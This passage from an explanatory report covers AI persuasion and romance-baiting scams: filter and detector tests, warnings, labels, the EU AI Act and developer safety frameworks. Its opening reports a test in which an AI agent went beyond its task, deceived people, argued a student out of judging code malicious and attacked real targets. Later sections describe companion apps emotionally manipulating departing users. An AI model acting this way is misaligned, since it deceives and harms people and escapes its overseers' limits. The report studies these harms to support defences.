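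$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.50}{0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.50} \approx 17\%$$

If the author controls the reviewer, the reviewer will approve the code whether or not it is malicious, so the chance that it is malicious should stay at 50%. A reader who can't tell which kind of reviewer approved it should choose an estimate between the two.

The student, who did not know that he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt his conclusion after he read replies from both accounts. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but the agent had nearly talked a careful person out of a correct judgement, and further argument in the thread might not have restored his confidence in it.

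Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). This figure doesn't measure how often the model deceives people, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and some involved no contact with anyone. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

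AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in pursuing its task, though the cause is not settled. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

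In October, AISI (2026) followed up by investigating how far the model's alignment, its tendency to act as intended and respect limits, had failed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mistaken belief therefore can't account for all of its behaviour, although a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guided its earlier actions.

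Anthropic repeatedly restarted the original run from a particular point to see what the model would do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The gap suggests that the model mattered as well as the test conditions. But the 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it doesn't show how often a fresh run would end in an attack.

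### False identities on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For about four months, ending in early 2025, the researchers' accounts posted comments written by language models. Some of the accounts used the false identity of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used another model to guess the target's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

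The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators and Reddit complained, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

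Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. An early draft of the study claimed that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. The draft never went through peer review, and the human rate came from ordinary users, who may have answered different posts and put in less effort. A delta is also a public statement by the target, and nobody measured the target's belief before or after it.

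The experiment shows that model-written comments under false identities went undetected for months on a forum where people had come to argue. It can't show how much the false identities added to the arguments, because that would require comparing the same comments with and without the invented biographies. For example, readers can check a legal argument from someone claiming to be a counsellor, but they have to take it on trust that the writer is one. The harm is easier to identify than the effect on opinions. People discussed personal subjects with someone who did not exist, and they had no chance to refuse.

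### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some replies are meant to keep a user in the conversation rather than change a belief. Companion apps offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or lover, and their makers typically earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye.

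Roughly four in ten of the six companion apps' replies to test farewells used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some replies expressed hurt that the user was leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. One app, which focuses on wellbeing, used no such tactics, so a companion built on a language model can avoid them. Because the farewells were tests, the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter these tactics.

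The researchers then tested the tactics on American adults in controlled chats. Some tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying farewell by up to 14 times, compared with a plain goodbye in reply. Because the researchers assigned the replies, this is good evidence that the tactics caused people to stay. It is weaker evidence about long friendships with a companion, since the participants had only just met theirs.

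Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. The anger fits reactance theory, but in the short run it kept users talking because they stayed to object. A company that counted only messages would count these objections as engagement. In a separate experiment, the same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the wording was coercive or needy.

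## Tests of filters, disclosure and warnings

Most messages in a romance-baiting scam look harmless on their own, so these scams are hard to catch with the text filters that developers commonly use. Companies and researchers have also tried having models refuse to help with scams, warning people, and requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Some of these measures reduce the number of frauds but don't help a target who already has doubts, because they give her nothing to check.

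### Filters that score one message at a time

A content filter sorts text into categories such as harassment or violent threats. A developer can run it on every message and flag a conversation if any message scores too high. If $s(m_t)$ is the score of the message at turn $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the filter flags the conversation when

$$\max_t \, s(m_t) > \tau$$

This formula does not account for the order of the messages, which matters a great deal in a fraud. Asking after someone's sick mother is kind, and mentioning a good investment is harmless by itself. But a stranger who asks about the mother every day for three weeks and then mentions the investment may be preparing a theft. The reply studied in this report, "You're right to be careful", also passes the filter because it is sensible by itself and serves a fraud only because of the messages before and after it.

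Gressel and colleagues tested three tools for developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before any investment. Three experts on romance-baiting scams reviewed 40% of these dialogues for realism. The table shows how many of the 250 dialogues each tool flagged.

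| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 244 (97.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| E-commerce scams | 189 (75.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Romance baiting | 5 (2.0%) | 47 (18.8%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Ordinary chats | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |

The researchers counted all 56 flags on romance-baiting dialogues as false positives because they found nothing wrong with the messages that triggered the filter, although every dialogue was a scam. In one case, OpenAI's tool had classified a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment, a flag that a human moderator would dismiss.

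Even so, OpenAI's tool flagged 47 scams and only one ordinary chat, so its flags were not quite random. Length may be one reason, because a filter has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags each message with probability $q$, the chance of at least one flag in $n$ messages is $1-(1-q)^n$. A rate of 18.8% over about 280 messages implies that $q$ is roughly one in 1,300. At that rate, 250 ordinary chats would produce a single flag only if they averaged about five messages. If they were longer, the teasing and flattery in the scams probably also contributed.

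OpenAI's tool and Perspective look mainly for toxic or harmful speech. Neither was built to detect fraud, which explains why they missed every tax scam, including the threats those dialogues contained. Explicit scams trigger Llama Guard's category for non-violent crime, but friendly conversation doesn't. The test shows that a developer who relies on these tools to stop romance baiting has almost no protection during the weeks when the scammer builds trust, though it doesn't show that the tools fail at their intended job.

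Llama Guard might do better once the scammer mentions money. But according to the insiders described earlier, senior staff usually take over at that point, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never see the request for money.

These filters run on the developer's side, so the target also has no way of knowing whether a message passed one.

### What Anthropic's 97% measures

Anthropic answered the study by citing its finding that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. It also told Greenberg that it had added new systems for detecting fraud. Greenberg's article calls the 97% a detection rate, but the figure describes what the model did when someone tried to use it for a scam. It doesn't measure the same thing as the filters' 0%, which is how often they detected scams run by someone else.

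Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains how the company tests the model in simulated conversations. Policy experts describe a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. A grader then applies criteria specific to the type of harm. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately in every turn. The tests leave out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, such as real-time monitoring, so a fraudster might face more obstacles than the simulated user did.

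Other results in the card suggest caution in the opposite direction. In conversations about child safety, Opus 5 responded appropriately 86% of the time without a system prompt and 99% with the one Anthropic uses in its chat app. A fraudster who builds an agent on Claude would write a different system prompt, so the higher figure may not apply. Anthropic also found that the model's failures in several areas clustered in requests framed as fiction, role-play or a mock-up.

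A fraudster can try again after a refusal. If 3% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 23 attempts. Failures probably cluster in particular scenarios, so a fraudster could succeed much sooner by finding a weak spot, or might never succeed without one. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more activity to detect.

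The 97% figure probably applies to complete scams, as the researchers replied. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, described how a fraudster could use a model for the friendly stage and a person for the last one. A model that always refuses to promote fake investments would not stop this fraudster, who would never ask it to promote one. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing separate results for conversations that stop before any mention of money.

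It would still have to decide what reply is appropriate at that stage. Refusing to write friendly messages would be absurd, but a model could decline to claim that it is human. Opus 5 did not decline when asked plainly in the retest described earlier.

### Detectors that use the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues propose looking at how a conversation develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of money. Detectors that process whole conversations predate their study. Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, built one called ConvoSentinel. It was designed for strangers on LinkedIn who pose as recruiters, journalists or academics, and it works in three steps:

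1. A small model picks out messages that ask for sensitive information.
2. A second model compares each such request, and the few messages before it, with similar excerpts from conversations already labelled as malicious or harmless.
3. A third model judges the whole conversation with the help of those results.

On 360 test conversations written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConvoSentinel had an average F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of malicious conversations that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 when given two worked examples, so ConvoSentinel's main advantages were that it needed 61.5% less input text and already scored 0.74 after five messages.

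In one conversation, a supposed journalist moved from general questions to the details of the target's data security, and played down the request by saying it was for educating readers. ConvoSentinel flagged this at the fifth message. GPT-4 Turbo flagged it only at the ninth, when the journalist asked for documents. The earlier flag matters for a sceptical target because it coincided with the reassurance, when she might still have been deciding whether to answer.

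Kumarage and colleagues later found that ConvoSentinel, running newer models, was only 68% accurate on their own simulated conversations. Detectors often missed attackers who built trust before asking for anything. This is unsurprising for ConvoSentinel, which starts by looking for requests. Their alternative, SE-OmniGuard, was 81.3% accurate. It uses several small models to examine the attacker's strategy, the information exchanged and the target's personality, and a larger model to combine the findings.

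Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a detector accuses honest people, but the published scores allow an estimate. If half of the test conversations were malicious, which fits the scores of the other detectors in the study, then a detector with accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$ has

$$\text{share of attacks caught} = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 2(1-A) - (1-\text{share caught})$$

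SE-OmniGuard's scores of $A = 0.813$ and $F = 0.815$ imply that it caught about 82% of attacks and flagged about 20% of harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate was about 5% for journalists, 11% for recruiters and 42% for people offering academic funding. A similar calculation gives ConvoSentinel a false-alarm rate of roughly 20% on its original test, although rounding in the published scores could change this by several percentage points.

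The researchers also gave SE-OmniGuard the target's personality traits, which a real detector would not have. Outside a simulation, a user would have to take a personality test or let the system infer her traits from her messages. Either would create a record that would be useful to a scammer.

A newer system did much better on a test that included real scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports its results on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them from real sources, and 150 harmless ones. The system missed two scams (1.6%) and raised four false alarms (2.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 6.7%). It used both a single-message detector and a conversation-level one, and 94 of the 128 scams were caught only by the conversation-level detector. This is strong evidence that most of these scams could not be recognised from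 any one message.

| Detector | Test conversations | Scams caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoSentinel | 360, written by a model | About 80% (calculated) | About 20% (calculated) |
| SE-OmniGuard | Written by models | About 82% (calculated) | About 20% (calculated) |
| The 2026 system with summary-based memory | 278, mostly real scams among the malicious ones | 98.4% | 2.7% |

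The tests differ too much for readers to rank the detectors from the table. For example, a tax scam with an obvious threat is easier to recognise than a recruiter who proceeds patiently. One of the newest system's two misses was a romance-baiting conversation that read like an ordinary friendship and never reached a request for money, a link or a password. The single-message filters also failed to catch this kind of conversation, but one example is too few to estimate how often the newest system would miss others like it.

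General safety models can also improve when they receive a whole conversation. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) tested MD-Judge and several versions of Llama Guard on whole conversations, and MD-Judge did best. On one dataset it had an F1 score of 0.90 and missed 4.5% of scams, which implies that about 15% of its alarms were false.

Predicting what a scammer will do next remains harder than recognising a scam. *PreScam* (2026) reduced 177,989 user reports to 11,573 scam conversations in 20 categories, and labelled the scammer's psychological moves and the victim's responses at each turn. Models used to predict the scammer's next move, or whether the conversation was near its end, picked up some cues but were poor at tracking how the risk grew. Because the labels cover both sides, researchers could use the dataset to study what real scammers do immediately after a target expresses doubt, which Yuan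 and colleagues' simulated dialogues could not show. People who report a scam have usually recognised it, so the dataset would underrepresent targets who never did.

A detector on the target's own phone gives her a second opinion in the sense that the scammer doesn't control it. But it analyses the scammer's words, so it can't show whether an investment platform holds any money. An alert would help more if it pointed her to something she could check, such as whether the firm is in the financial regulator's register.

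### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

The test sets contained many scams, but most real conversations are honest. As an illustration, suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 98% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 would be fraudulent and 99,900 honest.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 999 |
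| Not flagged | 2 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,097 alarms, 98 are correct, or about 9%. With the 2.7% false-alarm rate from the newest system's test, that share would fall to 3.5%. If a detector caught 80% of frauds and flagged 20% of honest conversations, about one in 250 of its alarms would be correct, and people would soon ignore it.

A company that blocked every flagged conversation would therefore interrupt ten honest ones for each fraud. An alert that only advises the user to check is much less costly, and the check can separate the frauds from the false alarms. Earlier in this report, an invented bank caller refused an independent check 90% of the time if he was a fraudster and 5% of the time if he was honest. Applied to the flagged conversations, those rates would give

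$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{flag and refusal}) = \frac{0.90 \times 98}{0.90 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 64\%$$

If the other person agreed to the check, the chance of fraud would fall to about 1%. This estimate assumes that the flag and the refusal are independent within each group, which may not be true, since a detector might flag someone for refusing.

The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on how common fraud is as on the detector. When a recent online acquaintance recommends an investment, the conversation is presumably fraudulent far more often than one time in 1,000. If one in ten such conversations were fraudulent, 92% of alarms from the same detector would be correct. Running it only on these conversations would spare most honest people false alarms, but it would give no warning during the weeks of friendly conversation before the recommendation.

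### Labels, warnings and training

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far participants changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

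This agrees with the earlier debunking experiments, in which a warning about the model's purpose reduced its effect only slightly. It doesn't show what a label would do in a romance-baiting scam, where part of the lie is that the target is talking to a person. With a label she could trust, she would know she was talking to a model, but not whether the investment was real. The absence of a label wouldn't show that the offer was honest, because human scammers don't need one.

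Training people to recognise phishing emails, a related problem, has had disappointing results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees trained after falling for an earlier message had a failure rate only about 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Most spent very little time on the training material. Phishing emails are usually single messages, so the result may not carry over to long conversations, though there is no obvious reason why it would be easier to teach people to recognise a scam that unfolds over weeks.

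Training can also appear to work because it makes people more suspicious of all news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on online games meant to teach players to spot misinformation. The games had made players more likely to call news false, including true news, without improving their ability to tell true news from false.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It measures a person's ability to distinguish honest speakers from liars by

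$$d' = z(\text{share of honest speakers believed}) - z(\text{share of liars believed})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that a target believes 80% of honest speakers and 40% of liars, and that after a general warning she believes 60% of honest speakers and 20% of liars. Her $d'$ is 1.1 in both cases, so she has become more suspicious but no better at judging. If she and others like her meet 990 honest speakers and ten liars, the warning saves two people from believing a liar and leads them to disbelieve another 198 honest speakers.

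The invented numbers exaggerate the likely effect of a warning, but suspicious people do sometimes disbelieve honest speakers. In the Turing tests described earlier, suspicious questioners took about a third of the humans for machines. A warning that only tells people to be careful could similarly make a patient doubt a doctor who is honestly trying to reassure her. Researchers who test warnings should therefore include honest speakers as well as deceptive ones, and report how often participants believed each.

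Advising people to make a specific check avoids much of this problem, because honest speakers can pass it. Gressel and colleagues suggest that users ask a partner they suspect to do something that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks. This would independently test whether the partner is a machine, at least until models learn the task. A human scammer would pass, and so might a worker who normally lets a model write the messages. For a request for money, ringing the bank on its published number is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

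### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses both manipulation and disclosure. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so a company can't escape it simply by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. But a regulator has to show that the technique seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness, which scammers look for.

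Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the disclosure duty for chatbots.

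A shop will probably comply with a duty to disclose that its sales assistant is an AI, but a criminal in a scam compound won't. The duty also may not cover the way the insiders described using ChatGPT, because a worker who pastes in a reply it drafted is arguably a person talking to another person.

The law could help targets indirectly if it led model companies to make their models disclose that they are AI regardless of the system prompt. Sincerely asking whether one is talking to an AI would then be a useful test of models from those companies, although a fraudster could still use a model without that restriction or write the answer himself. In the dryer example, the customer would learn from disclosure whether she is talking to a machine, but she would still have to check the manual to find out whether the dryer works in the cold.

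### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

Developers also set their own rules for testing models before release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The threat reports described in the previous section came from those investigations.

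Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, described earlier, show how a company might measure this ability.

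Pre-release testing and investigations could catch different problems. Testing can reveal that a model is unusually persuasive before anyone misuses it, but a model that helps steal one person's savings at a time may not reach a threshold set for severe, large-scale harm. Investigations find actual fraud, usually after some targets have lost money. In either case, the evidence goes to the developer, so a target who is wondering whether a new friend is real can't use it.
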